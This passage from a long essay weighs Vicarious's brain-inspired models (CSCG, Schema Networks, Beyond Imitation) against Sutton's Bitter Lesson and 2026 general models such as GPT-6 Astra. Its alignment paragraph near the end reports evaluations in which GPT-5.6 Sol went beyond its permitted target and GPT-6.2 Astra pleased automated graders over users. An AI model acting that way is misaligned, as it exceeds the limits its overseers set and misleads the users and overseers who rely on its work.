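The match is not perfect. In rats, place fields repeat across two identical rooms that face the same way but not across rooms that face opposite ways. The CSCG's fields repeated in both cases. The discrepancy went away when Vasudeva Raju and colleagues gave the model a sense of direction, which rats may well have. Retraining it in rooms with an asymmetric connection also removed most of the repetition. The paper also makes new predictions, such as that place fields should be larger in a room with a checkerboard floor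 than in one with a random pattern, because the checkerboard produces the same sequences all over the room.

### Recordings from mice

The best evidence for CSCG as a theory of the hippocampus comes from another laboratory. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) recorded thousands of neurons in each of 11 mice over days or weeks of learning. Each mouse ran on a ball through a virtual corridor. A pattern on the wall near the start showed whether water would be available at the nearer or the farther of two sites. The two versions of the corridor otherwise looked the same, so the mouse had to remember which one it was in.

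At first, the neurons responded similarly to places that looked alike. Typically, their responses to the identical grey stretches within a corridor separated first, and their activity then began to differ between the two versions of the corridor, starting with the stretch before the farther site and ending with the stretch before the nearer one.

Sun and colleagues trained several models on the same task and compared their internal activity with the mice's brain activity. The models included recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next; LSTMs, a more elaborate type of recurrent network; and transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

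| Model | Separates places that look alike? | Same order as the mice? |
|---|---|---|
| CSCG | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent networks whose units compete (softmax) | Yes | No |
| Spiking recurrent network with a biologically plausible learning rule | Yes | No |
| Recurrent networks with other standard units | No | – |
| LSTMs and transformers | Not by default | – |

Several models reach the right final state, so the order of learning is a demanding test. Only CSCG consistently matched that order, but it is an average, and individual mice varied. According to the paper, explaining it fully will take more work. The result also doesn't show that the brain runs expectation-maximisation, since a different algorithm could produce the same sequence of changes.

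The networks in the bottom rows of the table did not separate the places, but they still predicted the next observation accurately. An AI system can therefore do this task well without representing it the way a mouse does.

Sun and colleagues also found something like layout reuse. Three trained mice learned new wall patterns in an average of 147 trials, compared with 483 for the original ones, and their neural activity outside the pattern area stayed much the same. The researchers did not test whether CSCG would do the same.

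### Planning and exploring with the map

Other researchers have used CSCG in agents based on active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions both to reach its goals and to reduce its uncertainty. In *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments*, Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues (2023) gave the same learned map to two planners. One headed for the goal based on its best guess of where it was, while the other also favored actions that would help it work out where it was. Each planner had 400 attempts at each task.

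In an open room with distinctive corners, the two agents did not differ significantly. In a maze with few clues, the active-inference agent needed 7.92 steps on average and the simpler one 10.92. The gap was largest in a T-shaped maze where a coloured cue behind the agent showed which arm held the reward. The active-inference agent turned round to look and succeeded every time, while the simpler agent usually guessed and succeeded in 56.75% of attempts. CSCG supplied a usable map in every case, but an agent also needs a way to decide when to gather more information.

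A follow-up, *Bridging Cognitive Maps* (Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues, 2024), connected two CSCGs, one for the layout of a maze and one for the rule that determined where the next reward would be. The first represented the hippocampus and the second the prefrontal cortex, which helps plan behaviour. Cutting communication between the two graphs made the agent worse at choices that required remembering its last location, but not at the easier ones. Disrupting the hippocampus at the corresponding moments has the same effect in rats.

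*Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* (de Tinguy, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2024) describes a competing model that does not use CSCG. Its agent adds a place to its map as soon as it infers that one may lie behind a door, then goes there to check. The table gives the average number of steps each model took to learn how a set of rooms was connected. The minimum is the number of steps needed just to visit every room once.

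| Environment | Minimum | de Tinguy and colleagues | CSCG | CSCG with position supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 rooms | 11 | 14.4 | 231.9 | 221.3 |
| 3 × 3 rooms, repeated colours | 11 | 18.1 | 376.3 | 201.5 |
| 4 × 4 rooms, repeated colours | 15 | 48.9 | 509.5 | 387.5 |
| T-shaped maze, repeated colours | 9.5 | 14.3 | 592.5 | 282.7 |

The difference is large, but exploration accounts for part of it. The new agent seeks out unknown rooms, whereas CSCG does not and learns only from transitions it has experienced. The new agent also has strong built-in structure for tracking its position as it moves. Supplying CSCG with its position helped when colours repeated, but the difference remained large. This is a serious weakness for a robot that has to learn a new building quickly.

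Bart Dhoedt and Tim Verbelen co-wrote all three of these papers. The papers show outside interest in CSCG, but not that it has spread widely.

### From symbols to images

The original CSCG needs a fixed list of discrete observations, such as "brown" or "blue", so it cannot take in a camera image. Someone also has to set the number of clones for each observation in advance, and if there are too few, the model has to merge places that differ. In July 2026, Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues removed the first restriction in *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences*. They rewrote the model so that gradient descent, the standard training method of deep learning, could adjust its transitions, then trained it together with a neural network that turns each image into one of a small set of codes.

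The four test environments were grids in which each place had a digit, and many places shared the same digit. On every visit, the agent saw a different handwritten example of that place's digit. The largest grid had 87 places and ten digits. The system recovered every true connection in every environment, and its maps scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and false connections.

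These scores depend on which connections are counted. The researchers counted only those that the agent had used in more than 0.2% of its steps. When they counted every transition to which the model gave a probability above 1%, between 56% and 84% of the connections were false. Training also required careful balancing. Without it, the part of the model that learned the map overwhelmed the part that learned to process images, and the image codes collapsed.

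The number of clones is still fixed in advance. Nikzad and colleagues also note that their worlds are small, flat and unchanging, and that a map of fixed places does not track moving objects. An 87-place grid of digits is much simpler than a warehouse. Extending the approach to images also relied on deep learning.

### A possible link to language models

After the research team moved to DeepMind, some of its members used CSCG to study how language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without further training. This ability is called in-context learning. In *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023) showed that a CSCG can do something similar. Because its graph is easy to inspect, they could also see how it did so.

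To turn a CSCG into a language model, one treats each word as an observation and "go to the next word" as the only action. Suppose it has learned to reverse lists such as [A B C], and then meets a list of symbols it has never seen in that task. The transitions still describe how to reverse a list, but they lead to the wrong symbols. The solution is rebinding, which works much like the reuse of a room's layout:

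1. The model calculates how strongly the rest of the prompt predicts each symbol.
2. Where it confidently predicted the symbol that appeared, such as a bracket, it leaves the clones alone. These matches anchor the template.
3. Where it confidently predicted a different symbol, it marks the clones involved for change.
4. Expectation-maximisation attaches those clones to the new symbols, and the model completes the prompt.

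In the main test, the model had to apply 13 operations on lists and small matrices to unfamiliar symbols, given either an instruction in English or a single worked example. Accuracy depended heavily on the number of clones. The smallest model got nothing right. A model with ten times as many clones scored 54% on instructions and 49% on examples, and one with thirty times as many scored 89% and 91%. Even the largest model scored only 17% on instructions and 50% on examples when it had to shift the columns of a matrix.

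On a different benchmark, the model only had to identify which of five familiar sources had produced a text and continue it. With 50 clones per symbol, it was right more than 95% of the time on the longer examples, slightly better than published results for transformers and LSTMs. Like them, it failed when the text came from an unfamiliar source. In a test with invented words, a CSCG trained on English text processed one sentence in which "terras" replaced "planets", then used the new word correctly in another sentence. The researchers show only five such cases, too few to measure how reliably the model can do this.

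The experiments establish that templates and rebinding are sufficient for some in-context learning, but not that transformers work this way. Swaminathan and colleagues conjecture that a transformer's layers contain similar templates, which compete to match the prompt, but they did not look for them inside a trained language model. A transformer keeps its weights fixed while it reads a prompt, whereas rebinding changes part of the CSCG. The researchers consider this difference superficial, because one could rewrite rebinding as a longer computation with fixed weights.

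The difference in how the ability arises is harder to set aside. The researchers designed the rebinding procedure, including the threshold for what counts as a surprise, whereas transformers acquire in-context learning simply by training to predict the next word. The mouse study gives another reason for caution, since its transformers predicted well without forming the separate states that CSCG relies on. Its task was very different from language, so the study doesn't refute the conjecture, but it shows that similar performance can come from different internal workings.

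## Brain-inspired design compared with large general models

Vicarious made its case for brain-inspired design in October 2017, in the post that accompanied the *Science* paper. It assumed that evolution has given the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, a structure that makes the world easy to learn about. A program with a similar structure should therefore need fewer examples than one that starts as a blank slate, and cope better with unfamiliar situations.

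The company also argued that deep learning was not leading towards general intelligence. Ants are superb at tunnelling and salmon at navigating, but their brains reveal little about general intelligence, and Vicarious thought the same was true of networks that beat people at one game or at labelling photographs. In its view, common sense needs a single model that can answer all sorts of questions. For example, someone who reads that Sally hammered a nail into the floor knows without being told that the nail is vertical.

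Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), drew the opposite lesson from 70 years of AI research. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that building in human knowledge always helps at first, then stops helping, and eventually gets in the way. As computation becomes cheaper, general methods that can use much more of it win. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and search combined with learning from self-play later did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton advised researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, which are the kind of ideas RCN is built on.

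Sutton generalises from history and doesn't specify how much built-in structure is too much. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, which are also built in. The statistical methods that prevailed in speech recognition were hidden Markov models, and CSCG is a hidden Markov model with an extra restriction. His argument is also compatible with the brain having useful structure, because evolution found that structure through a very long search, and he objects to engineers trying to guess it.

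### George on GPT-3

George discussed GPT-3 in his 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, soon after OpenAI released the language model, which had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). He had not tried it, but he found it intriguing and expected larger versions to be more impressive and useful. He said GPT-3 had a model of text, and that "just scaling it up is not going to give us AGI".

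One of George's reasons was that text leaves out too much. For example, hardly anyone writes down that walking forwards is easier than walking backwards. He disagreed with Fridman's suggestion that compressing an enormous amount of text might force a network to form something like concepts, because the text did not contain the necessary information. His other reason was the design of transformers, which he thought lacked the feedback needed to run simulations. He believed that reasoning about causes and actions required a different family of models. He also proposed testing for AGI by having a system run experiments and revise its hypotheses in light of the results, which he considered a better test than completing text or solving puzzles.

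By then, Vicarious had built early versions of the parts George thought were missing. These versions are the company's best experimental evidence for its side of the argument.

### Schema Networks

In deep reinforcement learning, a network could become very good at a video game and then fail when someone changed the layout slightly. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) addressed this weakness with a model that learns the rules of the game and plans with them, instead of learning directly which button to press.

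A schema is a rule of the form "if all these conditions hold now, this will be true at the next step". One might be that if a piece of the paddle is here and the player presses left, it will next be one place to the left. The same rule applies anywhere on the screen. Several rules can predict the same event, and the event follows if any one of them has all its conditions met. To learn the rules, the program looks for a set W that makes

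(1/D) |y − f(X)| + C |W|

as small as possible. D is the number of training cases, y is what happened in them, and f(X) is what the rules predicted from the preceding situations X. |W| counts the conditions in all the rules, and C sets the penalty for complexity. An exact solution is out of reach except in very small worlds, so the program adds one rule at a time and accepts only rules that never make a false prediction in the training data. To plan, it assumes a future reward and works backwards to the actions that would bring it about.

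The researchers compared their model with A3C, then a leading deep reinforcement learning method, on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. They tested both on altered versions of the game without training either on those versions.

| Altered game | A3C, image only | A3C, also given the objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
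| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Target that moves after each hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling three balls, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

These scores are averages, and the comparison favored A3C in two ways. A3C trained on 200,000 frames, while Schema Networks trained on 100,000, and A3C's scores average only the best two of its five training runs. Raising the paddle changes none of the rules of Breakout, so a program that has learned the rules can still play. A3C had learned which actions to take on particular screens, and those screens no longer appeared once the paddle was raised.

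But A3C had practised on only one layout, and a wider range might have made it more adaptable. In another experiment, both programs trained on random arrangements of bricks, some of which lost them points, and then played a game with the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. Schema Networks averaged 5.77 and the better version of A3C averaged 1.55, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of either score.

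The experiments also made the task much easier for Schema Networks. The program received the objects ready-made, although a separate vision system was supposed to find them. The game had no chance events, which would have produced contradictory examples that the learning method could not handle. Kansky and colleagues acknowledged that the real world is less orderly.

### Beyond Imitation

The next project moved from games to robots. In *Beyond imitation* (2018; published in *Science Robotics* in 2019), Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues wanted a robot to work out a task from pairs of before-and-after pictures, as people do with furniture assembly diagrams. If the pictures show red shapes moving into a stack on the right, the robot should be able to do the same with real red objects on a table.

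The researchers designed a simulated computer with an eye, a hand, a few specialised memories and a "blackboard" for imagining objects. Its instructions include attending to a colour, moving the gaze, grabbing an object and pushing it until it touches something. A concept is a program made of these instructions, and learning one means finding a program that turns each "before" picture into its "after" picture:

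1. The system tries short programs by brute force and keeps those that work.
2. It learns from them which instructions tend to follow which.
3. It uses those patterns to search longer programs, most probable first, while neural networks predict details such as which colour to attend to.
4. It adds the new successes to its collection and repeats the process.

Some of the programs were inventive. In one task, the system had to move an object to the spot another had just left, and it remembered the spot by keeping its gaze there. In another, it arranged small circles in a ring by imagining a large circle that appeared in neither picture and pushing the small ones against it.

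The system learned 535 of 546 concepts when it could try up to 3 million programs, and most needed only a handful of examples. Every learned program worked on all 50 test images for its concept, which had different objects and backgrounds. The team tested five concepts on two robots. One robot succeeded in more than 90% of trials, and an older one with a blurry camera and a weaker gripper succeeded in about 70%. The researchers had chosen starting positions from which the program gave the right answer in simulation, so these percentages measure how well the robots carried out the programs.

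This is impressive generalisation from very little data, but in a small world. Objects slide on a flat table and stop when they hit something, and the researchers assumed that the system had already learned to see and knew how objects move. They also used these tabletop concepts to guide the design of the computer they were testing, so it is less surprising that the computer suits them well.

The result doesn't fully support Vicarious's side of the argument either. People designed the instructions, but the system found the programs through search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends. Without the neural networks' predictions, it learned only 150 concepts.

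### Where general models stand in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan, much as George wanted an AGI to learn from experiments. People can solve all the games, but leading AI models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its reasoning between requests. By late November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% and 100% on the two setups, according to ARC Prize results quoted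 in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to keep track of the game and plan. This resembles what Schema Networks did in Breakout. Gary Marcus, who has long advocated AI with explicit symbolic models of the world, called the finding vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He added that outsiders don't know how robust the ability is, or much about how the system works.

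Marcus has a point, and so did George when he said that general intelligence needs models of the world that can be run forwards. But Vicarious's engineers put the form of the rules into Schema Networks by hand, and there is no sign that OpenAI did anything similar for these games. Astra's rules look like the kind of discovery Sutton wanted when he called for "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

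George's claim about text is harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so the model differs from GPT-3 in more than size. He may have been right that predicting text alone would not be enough, but his belief that progress required a different family of models has held up less well.

The 2017 charge of narrowness has not held up. The same model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Its abilities are therefore not limited to one domain, as a salmon's skill at navigation is. Whether the model amounts to AGI is a separate dispute. There is no accepted test for AGI, and ARC Prize warns against treating a perfect score on its own benchmark as proof.

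Large learned models are now also used in Vicarious's old line of work. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, reported that Nomagic, a Polish-American company that sells warehouse robots for picking and packing goods, had put a vision-language-action model to work for a paying customer, a Swiss online retailer. Such a model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Nomagic aimed it at cases in which a robot gets stuck and calls for help, and says these calls fell by about half.

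The model still falls short of the 99.9% reliability that Nomagic says warehouses need, so the company's older, conventional software catches its errors and enforces safety. Nomagic trains the model on data from its working robots, which make millions of successful picks a month. Vicarious had promised to use much less data. Nomagic expects better models to make parts of the older software unnecessary, and Mowshowitz goes further, writing that robotics is "quickly falling to the bitter lesson". He cites GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 41% on a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20%. The trend is fairly clear, but a score of 41% is still too low for warehouse use.

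### The renewed bet at Astera

George still looks to the brain for guidance in building general AI. On 25 February 2026, Jed McCaleb (2026), who co-founded and runs the Astera Institute, announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that George had left DeepMind to head the institute's AI research. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who had worked on RCN, Schema Networks and *Beyond imitation*, came with him to lead work on world models with layers of latent variables. They work alongside a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, known for her research on how neural activity produces perception.

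Astera has committed over $1 billion to the effort over ten years, an average of more than $100 million a year. That is about five times what Vicarious raised in an average year, though the split between AI and neuroscience is not public. According to Astera's *Neuro-AI*, the researchers do not have to raise funds, make a profit or publish.

McCaleb justifies the programme with a list of things that current AI cannot do or does badly. Parts of the list have aged quickly.

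McCaleb's claim about long-range planning has held up worst. It said that current systems can't keep to coherent goals through complex sequences of actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests much of this directly, since a player has to find a goal, plan a route to it and change course as new information appears. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the adapted setup. On the test of operating a computer, OpenAI puts the model's working time at roughly 40 minutes per task. McCaleb's claim is now too broad as written, although these results don't show that models can manage months-long projects with vague goals.

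Continual learning is a better reason. People keep learning from experience for years, whereas a transformer's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 percentage points when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which shows how much memory matters. But remembering earlier events in a game falls far short of building up skill over a career. Developers may still find ways to add lasting memory to existing models without drawing on the brain. Vicarious had no finished answer either. CSCG, for example, needs someone to set its number of clones in advance.

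Whether large general models are data-efficient depends on whether one counts their training data. GPT-6 Astra learned most of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than a typical person, so it can learn at least some new tasks efficiently, but only after training on far more material than any person could read. Astera also points out that the brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb, while GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. The need for so much data is most clearly a problem in robotics, because nobody can download millions of warehouse picks from the internet. However, RCN's advantage on CAPTCHAs shrank within a year once others trained conventional networks more cleverly, and that could happen again.

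McCaleb's last reason is alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. He is right that the problem remains unsolved. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra was "pretty misaligned" and tended to please automated graders instead of doing what the user wanted.

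It is much less certain that brain-like systems would be any safer. A person can read a program from *Beyond imitation* line by line, which is an advantage, but nobody has shown that a much larger system of this type would stay readable, and brains themselves are not easy to read.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, agrees with Astera that the brain has something language models lack, but this worries him. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), he argues that human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models. The previous year's edition argues that nobody yet knows how the algorithm works, but that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or invent something similar, leading to AGI and superintelligence. If he is right, safety methods designed for language models may not carry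 over, and success at Astera would be dangerous unless alignment work kept up.

Astera measures its progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI. This is a sensible way to look for what is missing, but the tasks that qualify change as AI improves. ARC-AGI-3 would have qualified in March 2026 but barely did by September.

### What one company's outcome can show

Vicarious fits the pattern of Sutton's examples. It built human ideas about vision into its software and did well on small problems, but general methods then overtook it. However, several other things could have produced the same outcome.

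One factor is money, since Vicarious spent part of its funding on robots and on engineers for customers' sites. Selling robots may also have drawn people away from research, although Nomagic's experience suggests that a robot business can provide data for research.

The role of computing power is harder to determine. Vicarious's published experiments were small. In *Beyond imitation*, trying a million programs took about ten minutes on a single processor core, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues found only nine more concepts when they raised the limit from half a million programs to 3 million. They were already close to the maximum of 546, so this result is weak evidence of how the approach would scale to harder problems. CSCG's accuracy at in-context learning did rise steeply with more clones, but on small artificial tasks. A defender of Vicarious can therefore argue that nobody tested its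 ideas fairly at scale. Sutton would reply that hand-built knowledge tends to make a method harder to scale. If so, the experiments were small partly because of the design.

George told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he let biology constrain how his models recognise things, because experiments can trace that process step by step. He did not hold his learning algorithms to the same standard, because too little is known about how the brain learns. Vicarious therefore tested only some brain principles, mostly about perception. It did not test the general learning algorithm that Byrnes has in mind, and Sutton's argument would not count against such an algorithm, because Sutton favours general learning methods.

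The progress of general models is much stronger evidence for Sutton's view than the fate of Vicarious is, because it covers many laboratories and many kinds of task. Vicarious is a single case, in which the effects of funding, computing power, business plan and scientific ideas are hard to separate. The work at Astera will not separate them cleanly either, since it changes the budget and also removes the commercial pressure. A better test would be to train a brain-inspired model and a conventional one on the same data with the same computing power, then increase the data and computing power for both and see whether the performance gap grows or shrinks.
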